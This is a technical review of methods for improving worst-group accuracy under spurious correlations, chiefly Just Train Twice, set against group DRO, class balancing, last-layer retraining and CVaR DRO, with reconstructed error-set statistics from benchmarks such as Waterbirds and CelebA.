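These figures come from the revised version of the paper, which reports that the method closes 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. The abstract on the conference proceedings page gives 85%, and the slides of the conference talk give 73%, with slightly different results for several methods. The 75% is the mean of the shares calculated from the table for each dataset, which are 75% on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments.

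The 95% figure should be read with caution because Liu and colleagues also report that just balancing toxic and non-toxic comments on CivilComments gives a worst-group accuracy comparable to group DRO's. A method could therefore do well on this dataset by adjusting for the rarity of toxic comments, without learning anything about identities.

When Liu and colleagues tuned Learning from Failure on CivilComments, the best value of $q$, which controls how strongly the first network ignores difficult examples, was 0.00001. At that value the special loss is almost identical to ordinary cross-entropy, so tuning had nearly eliminated the mechanism meant to keep the first network biased.

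### The group labels in the validation set

Neither run of Just Train Twice uses group labels, but Liu and colleagues used them to choose $T$, $\lambda$, the learning rate, the regularisation strength and when to stop the second run. They compared models on a validation set, which is a set of examples held out from training, and kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. Calculating that accuracy required group labels for the validation examples.

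They then repeated the tuning with average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

All the percentages are worst-group test accuracies. Just Train Twice lost 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, and fell below standard training (72.6% and 47.2%). The comparison with standard training is a little unfair, since standard training was tuned on worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that tuning on average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training, conditions under which a network memorises its rare examples.

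The length of the first run, $T$, is particularly important. When Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and fell on either side. A user without group labels couldn't tell from the error set whether the first run had stopped at a useful point, because the set is only a list of mistakes at any value of $T$.

The method does not need many labelled examples, however. Liu and colleagues shrank the validation sets and tuned again:

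| Share of validation set kept | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is about 120 images, and a twentieth of CelebA's is 993. With only 60 Waterbirds images, accuracy fell by more than ten points. This isn't surprising, because if the four groups were equal in size, each would have 15 images and one mistake would move a group's accuracy by nearly seven points. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found the same weakness in simulations of a different family of methods, and advises tuning on the overall loss when validation data are scarce. That advice would work badly for Just Train Twice, given what happened when Liu and colleagues tuned on average accuracy.

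With this method, a hundred or so labelled birds can stand in for 4,795, which helps when the bias is known and the obstacle is the cost of annotation. It helps much less when the bias is unknown, because an annotator must already have decided that backgrounds matter before labelling those hundred birds. The Waterbirds validation set depends on that knowledge even before anyone labels it, because its makers split each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds.

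The labels also influence which errors the method uses, because each value of $T$ gives a different error set and the validation score determines the choice. Liu and colleagues credit this score with leading the method to error sets that help the chosen groups. If they had labelled the birds by size instead of background, the same procedure might have chosen a different error set. They acknowledge that practitioners must know about any misleading correlation to define the groups, which may be difficult in real applications.

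### How much does the error set add?

If the validation labels are valuable, they should help standard training too. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested this by trying 50 random combinations of settings for every method on each dataset, running each five times, and selecting by worst-group validation accuracy. They included a simple baseline that samples each class equally often during training, which requires only the ordinary labels.

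| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Class balancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 75.6% | 82.9% | 86.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 67.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 67.8% | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| Mean | 73.5% | 74.1% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

Most of the advantage of Just Train Twice disappeared. Its scores were one or two points below the original ones on Waterbirds and CivilComments, and five or six points below on MultiNLI and CelebA, though the CelebA results varied a lot between runs. Scores for standard training changed more, rising by 13 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA. The only clear gain left for Just Train Twice was on CivilComments, where class balancing achieved practically the same result.

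This is one replication, and it searched more settings than the original, including much smaller batches. But it suggests that much of the improvement in the original table came from comparing a well-tuned method with a less well-tuned baseline. Standard training on Waterbirds, with the same kind of network, has scored 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, 72.6% in Liu and colleagues' and 85.5% here. This spread is larger than the gain Just Train Twice originally claimed.

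Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also selected models by average validation accuracy. Mean worst-group accuracy fell by 19.7 points to 54.4% for Just Train Twice, and by 15.6 points to 57.9% for standard training. Group DRO, which uses a group label for every training example, fell to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that standard training reached with group labels only in the validation set. On these four datasets, at least, group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training one.

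### Tuning without group labels

The simplest substitute is *worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on the class the model handles worst. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Change is Hard*, a benchmark of 20 methods and 12 datasets. On six representative datasets, when training was stopped at the highest worst-class accuracy, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points lower than with the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points lower when training was stopped at the highest average accuracy.

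The rule works well when the group with the lowest accuracy belongs to a class with low accuracy overall, as blond men do in CelebA. It can miss a small group in a class that the model otherwise classifies accurately. If a validation set had the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and still get 95% of waterbirds right.

Even with better model selection, Just Train Twice barely improved on standard training. Across Yang and colleagues' 12 datasets, with no group labels at any stage and models selected by worst-class accuracy, it averaged 60.1% on the worst group, compared with 59.9% for standard training. Learning from Failure averaged 52.9%, and resampling the classes to equal size averaged 64.3%. Results for Just Train Twice varied widely by dataset. It was 19 points ahead of standard training on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays,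 but 9 points behind on CelebA and 12 behind on CivilComments.

Other researchers replace the missing labels with estimated groups. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters the training images by their visual features, assigns the validation images to the same clusters, and tunes the model by its performance on the worst cluster. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) trains two classifiers on separate halves of the data and trains each to reproduce the other's confident mistakes, which strengthens their bias. It chooses the classifiers' settings by the number of mistakes reproduced, then uses them to assign groups to both training and validation examples. The paper reports that these groups work as well as human annotations.

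*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) uses a biased classifier's predictions in place of the bias attribute, for both training and validation. It reports results that match or beat methods tuned with real bias labels. But this brings the single-bias assumption into validation. If the biased classifier mistakes one waterbird for a landbird because of the trees behind it, and another because the photograph is blurred, both are assigned to the same estimated group. A good validation score then means the final model has corrected the first model's mistakes, whatever caused them.

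Estimated groups are still used. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tunes its group-based baselines on true validation groups where they exist and on estimated ones elsewhere. Its own method depends less on tuning in at least one respect, since worst-group validation accuracy on the Adult dataset stayed between 70.37% and 70.44% across the tested values of one setting.

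*Let Samples Speak* (2025) proposes a method that finds minority groups from how samples cluster, and reports worst-group accuracy comparable to or better than that of methods that use bias labels, including group DRO. Its comparison table marks Just Train Twice as needing no bias labels for training or validation, but the scores it lists, 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, are ones Liu and colleagues obtained by tuning on labelled groups. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) also lists Just Train Twice among methods that "do not rely on group annotations", and takes baseline results from the original papers where possible. The published scores for Just Train Twice are much lower without labelled validation groups. Liu and colleagues got 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA when they tuned on average accuracy, and Yang and colleagues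 got 71.2% and 48.3% when they tuned on worst-class accuracy.

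## What the misclassified examples in Just Train Twice were

Just Train Twice upweights the training examples that its first model misclassifies, on the assumption that they contradict the model's bias. Liu and colleagues checked this assumption using the examples' group labels, which neither training run uses. The worst-performing groups were heavily overrepresented among the mistakes, but on Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the mistakes were bias-aligned.

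### Precision, recall and enrichment

Suppose that a group $g$ contains $n_g$ of the $n$ training examples, and that $E$ is the error set. Then

$$\text{recall}_g = \frac{|E \cap g|}{n_g}, \qquad \text{precision}_g = \frac{|E \cap g|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{enrichment}_g = \frac{\text{precision}_g}{n_g/n}.$$

*Recall* is the share of the group that the first model misclassified, and *precision* is the share of the error set that comes from the group. *Enrichment* is precision divided by the group's share of the training set, so it would be about 1 for every group in a random sample of that set. A very small group can have high enrichment and still make up little of the error set.

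Liu and colleagues report precision and recall for the worst group on each dataset, meaning the group on which standard training had the lowest test accuracy:

| Dataset | Worst group | Recall | Precision | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation word | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
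| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

Just Train Twice describes the recall and precision of its error sets as relatively high. That is fair for recall, since the error sets contained most examples from the worst group on every dataset. Precision is high only relative to how rare these groups are. Even on Waterbirds, about four in five errors came from other groups.

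Low precision for one group is compatible with the single-bias assumption, because other groups, such as landbirds on water, also conflict with the bias. Testing the assumption requires knowing the make-up of the whole error set.

### Reconstructing the Waterbirds error set

Liu and colleagues do not list how many images from each group were in the error set, but the percentages they report are enough to calculate the counts. The first model misclassified 87.5% of the 56 waterbirds on land, which is 49 images. These were 19.1% of the error set, so the set had about 257 images. Each remaining count is the group's enrichment times its share of the training set times 257. For example, the count for waterbirds on water is $2.40 \times (1057/4795) \times 257$, or about 136.

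| Group | Training images | Published enrichment | Images in the error set (calculated) | Share of group misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 87.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.97 | 69 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.1% |

(The counts add up to 258 because of rounding.)

Only 118 of these images (46%) show a bird that conflicts with its background. The other 140 are bias-aligned, and nearly all show waterbirds on water. The error set also left out about half of the 240 bias-conflicting images in the training data. The assumption that errors reflect a single bias was therefore false on this dataset.

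The first model was still strongly biased, as the last column shows. It misclassified 13% of waterbirds on water but 87.5% of those on land, and 0.1% of landbirds on land but 37% of those on water. But there were more than four times as many waterbirds on water as bias-conflicting images of both kinds combined, so even a 13% error rate produced the largest group of mistakes. Because 72% of the errors were waterbirds, someone who saw only the list of errors might reasonably conclude that the model had trouble with waterbirds.

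Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model misclassified waterbirds on water because the waterbird label is rare. The error rates fit this explanation, since the model misclassified waterbirds on water about a hundred times as often as landbirds on land, although the background is helpful in both groups. Waterbirds might also be harder to recognise, and a few of the images might be mislabelled, but the group counts are not enough to separate these causes.

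### What a hundred copies do

With the published setting of $\lambda = 100$, upweighting the reconstructed error set changes the training data as follows:

| Group | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 23.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 47.9% |
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 12.8% |

Upweighting raises waterbirds from 23% of the data to 64%, so the rare class becomes the common one. The background also loses most of its predictive value. Waterbirds go from 85% to 67% of the birds on water, and from 1.6% to 56% of the birds on land.

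Such a large $\lambda$ did not turn water into a strong sign of a landbird because the error set also contains 136 waterbirds on water. These images, each copied a hundred times, offset the extra landbirds. They are false positives if the goal is to find bias-conflicting images, but they keep the backgrounds close to balanced.

### The other three datasets

The same calculation for CelebA gives an error set of about 14,000 images. Roughly 1,300 are blond men and 10,600 are blond women, whose hair colour agrees with the bias. Liu and colleagues again attribute this to the rarity of the blond label. Fifty copies of each error raise the blond share of the training set from 15% to about 72%.

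The published enrichments for the two dark-haired groups, 0.32 for men and 0.01 for women, are probably swapped. A model that associates blond hair with women should misclassify dark-haired women more often than dark-haired men, and standard training did score lower on the women. As printed, the four groups add up to 99.2% of the error set, which is slightly further from 100% than rounding can explain. Swapping the two values gives 100.1%. Either way, at least three quarters of the errors were bias-aligned.

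On MultiNLI, the error set held around 30% of the training data, and its make-up was close to that of a random sample. The bias attribute, a negation word, was absent from about 96% of the misclassified pairs and 93% of all training pairs. Negation still clearly affected the first model, since neutral pairs with a negation word had an enrichment of 2.2 and contradictions with one had 0.19.

The CivilComments error set had almost nothing to do with identities. Here are the enrichments that Liu and colleagues report for the eight identities:

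| Identity mentioned | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 8.58 | 0.05 |
| Christian | 8.58 | 0.03 |
| LGBTQ | 8.58 | 0.07 |
| Other religion | 8.56 | 0.04 |
| Black | 8.53 | 0.07 |
| White | 8.49 | 0.09 |
| Female | 8.49 | 0.05 |
| Male | 8.48 | 0.06 |

The first model evidently labelled nearly every comment non-toxic. If its error set had contained exactly the 30,515 toxic comments, the enrichment would have been 8.8 for every toxic group and 0 for every non-toxic one. The actual set had about 30,400 comments and enrichments very close to those values. Tuning selected a different optimiser for the first model than for the second, which may be why the first learned so little.

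Harmless comments that mention Muslims were about twenty times rarer among the first model's mistakes than in the training data. They should have been common among those mistakes if the model had learned to treat a mention of Muslims as evidence of toxicity. Using six copies of each error raises the share of toxic comments in the data from 11% to a little over 40%, assuming the first model did about as badly on toxic comments that mention no identity. The method was therefore close to plain class balancing, which would explain why class balancing did just as well on this dataset.

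### Removing and swapping the errors

Two experiments on Waterbirds tested which properties of the error set the second model needs:

| Error set | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86.7% |
| Without the waterbirds on water | 80.7% |
| Each image swapped for a random one from the same group | 86% |

Discarding the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered accuracy by six points. If the error set worked only by collecting counterexamples to the bias, removing those images should have improved accuracy or left it unchanged. Accuracy was still eight points above standard training, so the bias-conflicting images evidently contributed as well.

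The size of the drop depends partly on $\lambda$. With the waterbirds on water removed and $\lambda$ still at 100, landbirds would make up 87% of the birds on water but only 44% of those on land, so the background would again help predict the label, with water now indicating a landbird. In a broader version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues removed either all the bias-aligned errors or all the bias-conflicting ones. Both removals significantly lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. Liu and colleagues caution, however, that they had tuned $\lambda$ for the full set of errors, and that a smaller value might have recovered some of the loss.

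The swap tests more directly whether the particular mistakes matter. If each error revealed something about what the first model had learned, a random bird from the same group should have been less useful. It was almost as good, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the number of images from each group matters, while the exact images do not seem to. The error set helped because it gave extra weight to roughly the right groups.

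However, the test is weaker for the worst group than for the others. The error set already contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so swapping could replace at most 7 of them with different images from that group.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the bias-aligned errors with randomly chosen bias-aligned images, without keeping the two kinds of bird in proportion. Worst-group accuracy fell significantly, which at first seems to contradict the result of the swap. They suggest that the method had picked out informative examples, but also that a change in label balance could be responsible. The counts favour label balance, because the original 140 bias-aligned errors were nearly all waterbirds, whereas 140 random bias-aligned images would include about 108 landbirds. Replacing the bias-conflicting errors at random changed the proportions less and lowered accuracy only slightly.

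Liu and colleagues also tried what amounts to a perfect error set. Using the true group labels, they upweighted all the bias-conflicting images and no others:

| Images upweighted | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| All bias-conflicting images | 75.9% | 57.2% |
| The first model's errors | 86.7% | 81.1% |

Upweighting the misclassified examples worked much better than upweighting the bias-conflicting examples they were supposed to identify. On CelebA, this is because the bias-conflicting examples include 71,629 dark-haired women and only 1,387 blond men. Upweighting both groups equally makes blond hair even rarer in the training data. On Waterbirds, 77% of the bias-conflicting images are landbirds, the same share as in the training set, so upweighting them leaves waterbirds as rare as before.

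Accurate group labels are still useful. As Liu and colleagues note, someone who has them can give each group its own weight, and earlier work achieved much higher worst-group accuracy that way. A single weight for all counterexamples to the bias addresses only one reason a model may do poorly on a group.

### Balancing classes and groups directly

If the benefit came from rebalancing, it should be possible to rebalance without any errors. In the comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, sampling the classes equally averaged 76.2% on the worst group and Just Train Twice 74.1%. They also tried three other ways of balancing the data:

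| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut every class to the size of the smallest | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Sample groups equally | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Cut every group to the size of the smallest | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |

Sampling classes equally took about half as long per epoch as Just Train Twice. Balancing the groups did better still, but it requires a group label for every training example.

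Cutting the classes to equal size did worse than standard training on three datasets and barely better on CelebA, so equal class sizes alone are not enough. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this method can discard most of a small group because it randomly chooses which examples to keep within each class.

MultiNLI is a useful check because its three classes are equal in size, so a rare class cannot explain an improvement there. Just Train Twice helped least on this dataset in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and it gained nothing in the replication. Balancing the groups did little better, while group DRO reached 78.0%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues attribute the poor result from balancing to the weak bias in MultiNLI. When few pairs contain a negation word, removing the correlation gains little, and balancing the groups means discarding or rarely using much of the data. The weak bias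 may also explain part of Just Train Twice's poor result.

Class balancing can raise worst-group accuracy while leaving the bias attribute almost as informative as before. On Waterbirds, it makes the two kinds of bird equally common, but 95% of each kind still appear on their usual background. Waterbirds rise from 1.6% to 5% of the birds on land, so a land background is slightly weaker evidence of a landbird. A model could score better on waterbirds on land by predicting "waterbird" more readily, without changing how it uses the background.

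### Whether the first model had learned the birds

A mistake on a waterbird in a forest could mean that a model never learned what waterbirds look like, or that it did learn but gave more weight to the trees. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated the two by testing ordinary networks on the same kinds of birds against plain grey backgrounds:

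| Training images | Worst group, original backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Half on the usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All on the usual background | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on the usual 95% mix misclassified about a quarter of the worst group, but it recognised those birds nearly as well as the others when the background was removed. Even the network that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background could do this. Its mistakes on the original images were therefore poor evidence of which features it had learned.

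Similar worst-group scores can have different causes. The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned from that training that water goes with waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on the original images was 75.2%, about the same as the biased network's. The unfamiliar backgrounds may have lowered its accuracy, or it may have retained associations from earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs.

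Kirichenko and colleagues used this finding to build a method called *deep feature reweighting*. A network's last layer combines the features computed by the earlier layers into a prediction. The method keeps the earlier layers of a network trained in the ordinary way and replaces the last one with a new layer, fitted on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. These examples come from the validation set, whose group labels other methods use only for tuning.

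| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Changing only the last layer raised these worst-group accuracies to about the level of group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI, so the earlier layers must already have contained much of the information needed for the harder groups.

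They also found a limit, using images made of two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, an easy bias attribute, and the bottom half determined the correct label. When the two halves always agreed in training, networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer could still classify the bottom half accurately if it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but much less accurately if it was a photograph of a car or truck. A network can fail to learn a difficult feature properly when an easy one always predicts the label. When the halves agreed in 99% or 95% of training images, the new layer came close to the best possible accuracy on all three tasks.

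These networks had completed ordinary training, whereas the identification model in Just Train Twice is strongly regularised and stopped early, so it may have learned less about birds. But one cannot tell from its mistakes how much it has learned, since both kinds of failure produce the same wrong answer.

### Whether better balance is enough

Much of this may not matter to someone who only wants a more accurate classifier. Liu and colleagues found that enrichment was roughly highest for the groups on which standard training did worst. A classifier can do badly on a group because of a bias, a rare label or both, and giving the group extra weight can help in each case. An error set limited to counterexamples to one bias would not address the other causes, as the experiment with true labels showed.

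False positives may also do little damage. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) tested a detector on Waterbirds, where it flagged about twice as many images as the minority groups contained. Rebalancing on those images still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the majority groups fell by one or two points. The paper argues that recall matters more than precision, because upweighting a majority image that the model already classifies correctly does little harm. This was a single run on one dataset, but it fits the results of Just Train Twice, where false positives helped.

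Work on last-layer retraining supports the same defence. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) balanced the retraining data by class but not by group. Averaged over the four datasets, this achieved 94% of the worst-group accuracy of group-balanced retraining, compared with 76% without class balancing. On Waterbirds, though, balancing the classes also balances the groups, because of how the validation set was made.

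LaBonte and colleagues also retrained the last layer on selected examples only. Choosing examples on which a fully trained network and an early-stopped one disagreed generally worked better than choosing misclassified ones. On every dataset, it came within about three points of retraining on balanced groups. They think the difference suggests that something about the examples besides group balance may matter, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the swap experiment on Waterbirds.

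Later experiments nevertheless indicate that most of the benefit comes from balance. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both the original training data and the data used to retrain the last layer, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining improved results significantly only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original data. They had expected the improvement to come from how a network's features cluster late in training, but their measurements did not support this.

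Hill and colleagues extend this account to automatic feature reweighting, a method that retrains the last layer with more weight on examples the original network handled badly. The weight of example $i$ is

$$\omega_i \propto \beta_{y_i} \exp(-\gamma \hat{p}_i),$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label, $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of examples in that class, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly poor predictions count. At $\gamma = 0$, this is simply class balancing. At $\gamma = 4$, an example with a probability of 0.05 has about 43 times the weight of one from the same class at 0.99. Hill and colleagues argue that the method succeeds mainly because these weights bring the groups closer to balance without using their labels.

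Better balance can improve accuracy without ending a model's reliance on the bias attribute. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied deep feature reweighting to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had coloured patches on the skin beside them, but none of the malignant ones did. They digitally added patches to some malignant images in the validation and test sets to fill the missing group.

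Retraining on balanced groups raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64.4% to 85.8%, while accuracy on benign lesions without patches fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Le and colleagues then mapped which parts of each image activated individual units in the network. Retraining had switched off many units that responded mainly to patches, but had kept some that responded to the lesion when no patch was present and to the patch when there was one. Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps can be inaccurate, and these results come from only one dataset.

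The accuracies also suggest that the retrained model still used patches. It correctly classified 98.6% of malignant lesions with patches, compared with 85.8% of those without. For benign lesions, the figures were 95.8% and 77.7%. A model that ignored patches would probably not do better on both classes when a patch was present. The retrained model may have learned to tell real patches from digitally added ones, in which case even a perfectly balanced retraining set gave it a new shortcut.

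## Upweighting high losses to protect unrecorded demographic groups

A company that runs a speech recogniser usually has no record of its users' race, gender or dialect, so it cannot check its model's errors against group labels as Liu and colleagues did. Fairness researchers were working on this problem before Learning from Failure appeared, and they used a similar method, giving more weight to the examples with the highest losses. Unlike Learning from Failure, they aimed to lower the loss of whichever group the model performs worst on, whatever the reason, so the errors do not have to reflect a single bias. Their methods do assume that high losses fall largely on people in disadvantaged groups.

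### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that retrain on data from their own users. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a certain accent, more of them give up on it. The next training set then contains fewer of them, standard training gives their losses less weight, and the next model may be worse for those who stayed. In the paper's model, the expected number of users from group $k$ changes from one round of training to the next as

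$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average loss, $\nu$ is the share of users who stay (which falls as the loss rises), and $b_k$ is the number of new arrivals. Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 users a round and lose a share equal to their error rate. With a constant error rate of 10%, a group settles at 10,000 users. At 50%, it settles at 2,000.

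Starting with equal groups doesn't prevent this. Suppose a model outputs a single number. Half the users want −1, half want 1, and each user's loss is the distance between the output and the number they want. Every output from −1 to 1 gives the same average loss. But if one user who wanted 1 leaves, outputting −1 gives the lowest average loss. Minimising the loss of the worse-off group would give 0 whatever the group sizes.

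Hashimoto and colleagues therefore minimise the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data within a certain distance of the original. They prove that, with a large enough distance, this worst case is at least as high as the loss of every group above a chosen minimum size. In practice, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - \eta,\, 0)^2\big],$$

so examples with a loss below the threshold $\eta$ do not count at all, and those above it count by the square of the excess. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, standard training began fair, but in most runs one group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds. The robust method kept that group's accuracy at around 80%.

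Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text prediction, training simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English and varying the share of each dialect. 1,000 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each copied ten tweets in one of the dialects with the help of one of the models, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. From these answers, the researchers simulated how the user base would change over time. For African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard-American English.

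The experiment shows that the method can help a group it has no label for, but no real users quit during it. It used the tweets a worker copied as a proxy for the worker's own dialect, and the dialect labels were estimates. The workers' comments suggested that they valued completing slang more than completing common words, so part of the improvement may come from a preference that the training loss does not measure.

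### A bound on every group above a certain size

*CVaR DRO* (CVaR stands for conditional value at risk) is a simpler version of the idea. It minimises the average loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples:

$$\max_{q}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1, \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

The weights $q_i$ add up to 1, and none can exceed $1/(\alpha n)$. The weighted loss is therefore largest when the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest losses each get the maximum weight and the rest get none.

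The average loss of the fraction $\alpha$ of users with the highest losses is at least as high as the average loss of any group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ or more of the data. Take 1,000 users and $\alpha = 0.1$. No group of 100 users can have a higher average loss than the 100 users with the highest losses. A group of 200 cannot have a higher average loss than the 200 users with the highest losses, and their average is no higher than that of the top 100. The bound holds however the group is defined, so it covers dialects, age bands and combinations that nobody has thought of.

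The bound is conservative because it also covers a "group" formed by collecting the model's mistakes. Suppose the model makes 50 mistakes on the 1,000 users, and each mistake counts as a loss of 1. The worst 100 users then have an average loss of 0.5, wherever the mistakes fall. If all 50 mistakes are in one group of 100, that group has an error rate of 50%. If they are spread evenly, every group has an error rate of 5% and the bound is ten times too high. Cross-entropy carries more information because it also reflects how badly the model does on each example, but it doesn't remove the problem.

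Hashimoto and colleagues expect their bound to be tight when people in the same group have similar losses. It is loosest when a group that does well on average includes a few people with very high losses, because training then concentrates on them. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* similarly warns that the "least advantaged group" may consist mainly of misclassified examples, and that helping them may do little for a disadvantaged community.

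### Fixed and recomputed error sets

Liu and colleagues compared CVaR DRO with Just Train Twice, tuning both on worst-group validation accuracy. CVaR DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. It beat standard training by 17 points on CelebA but by at most about three points on the other datasets, and it was 5 to 17 points behind Just Train Twice. When they tuned CVaR DRO on average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.0% on Waterbirds and 36.1% on CelebA.

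They then looked at which examples CVaR DRO was upweighting. On Waterbirds, the best value of $\alpha$ was 0.2, which upweighted 959 images, nearly four times as many as in Just Train Twice's error set. Waterbirds on land reportedly made up between 1% and 10% of these images during training, compared with 19% of the fixed error set. The upper figure is puzzling, since all 56 waterbirds on land would be less than 6% of 959 images. At some points CVaR DRO was upweighting as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, whereas the fixed set contained nearly 90%.

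The CelebA result is a better test of the theory. CVaR DRO upweighted a fraction $\alpha = 0.00852$ of the training images, or 1,387, which is the same as the number of blond men in the training set. If high losses identified the worst-off group, most of the upweighted images would be of blond men. But only 13% of the blond men were among them, and the other 1,200 or so upweighted images came from other groups.

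Unlike Just Train Twice, CVaR DRO selects its examples again at every step. To see whether this mattered, Liu and colleagues changed Just Train Twice on Waterbirds so that it periodically replaced the error set with the final model's current mistakes, and retuned all the settings each time:

| Epochs between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
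| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |

Frequent updates clearly hurt, probably because the model learns the upweighted images, they drop out of the error set, and it then does badly on them again. But the results do not improve steadily with longer intervals, and Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a fixed set appears critical is too strong. With updates every 30 or 50 epochs, the method did at least as well as the original with a fixed set (86.7%), although the best model in the 50-epoch version may have come before the first update.

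### Limiting the weights to patterns in the data

A badly served group often has something in common besides its high losses, such as a postcode or an occupation. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, use this to avoid chasing isolated errors. They train a classifier against a second model, the adversary, which assigns the weights:

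$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_\phi(x_i, y_i)\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta), \qquad \lambda_\phi(x_i, y_i) = 1 + n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j, y_j)}.$$

The adversary's output $f_\phi$ lies between 0 and 1, and training raises it where the classifier's losses are high. Adding 1 keeps every example in the training data. The adversary takes only a person's features and correct label as input, so it cannot upweight one misclassified person without also upweighting others with the same label and similar features. A more flexible adversary could pick out smaller groups but would be more likely to fit outliers. On these small datasets, a linear adversary worked best.

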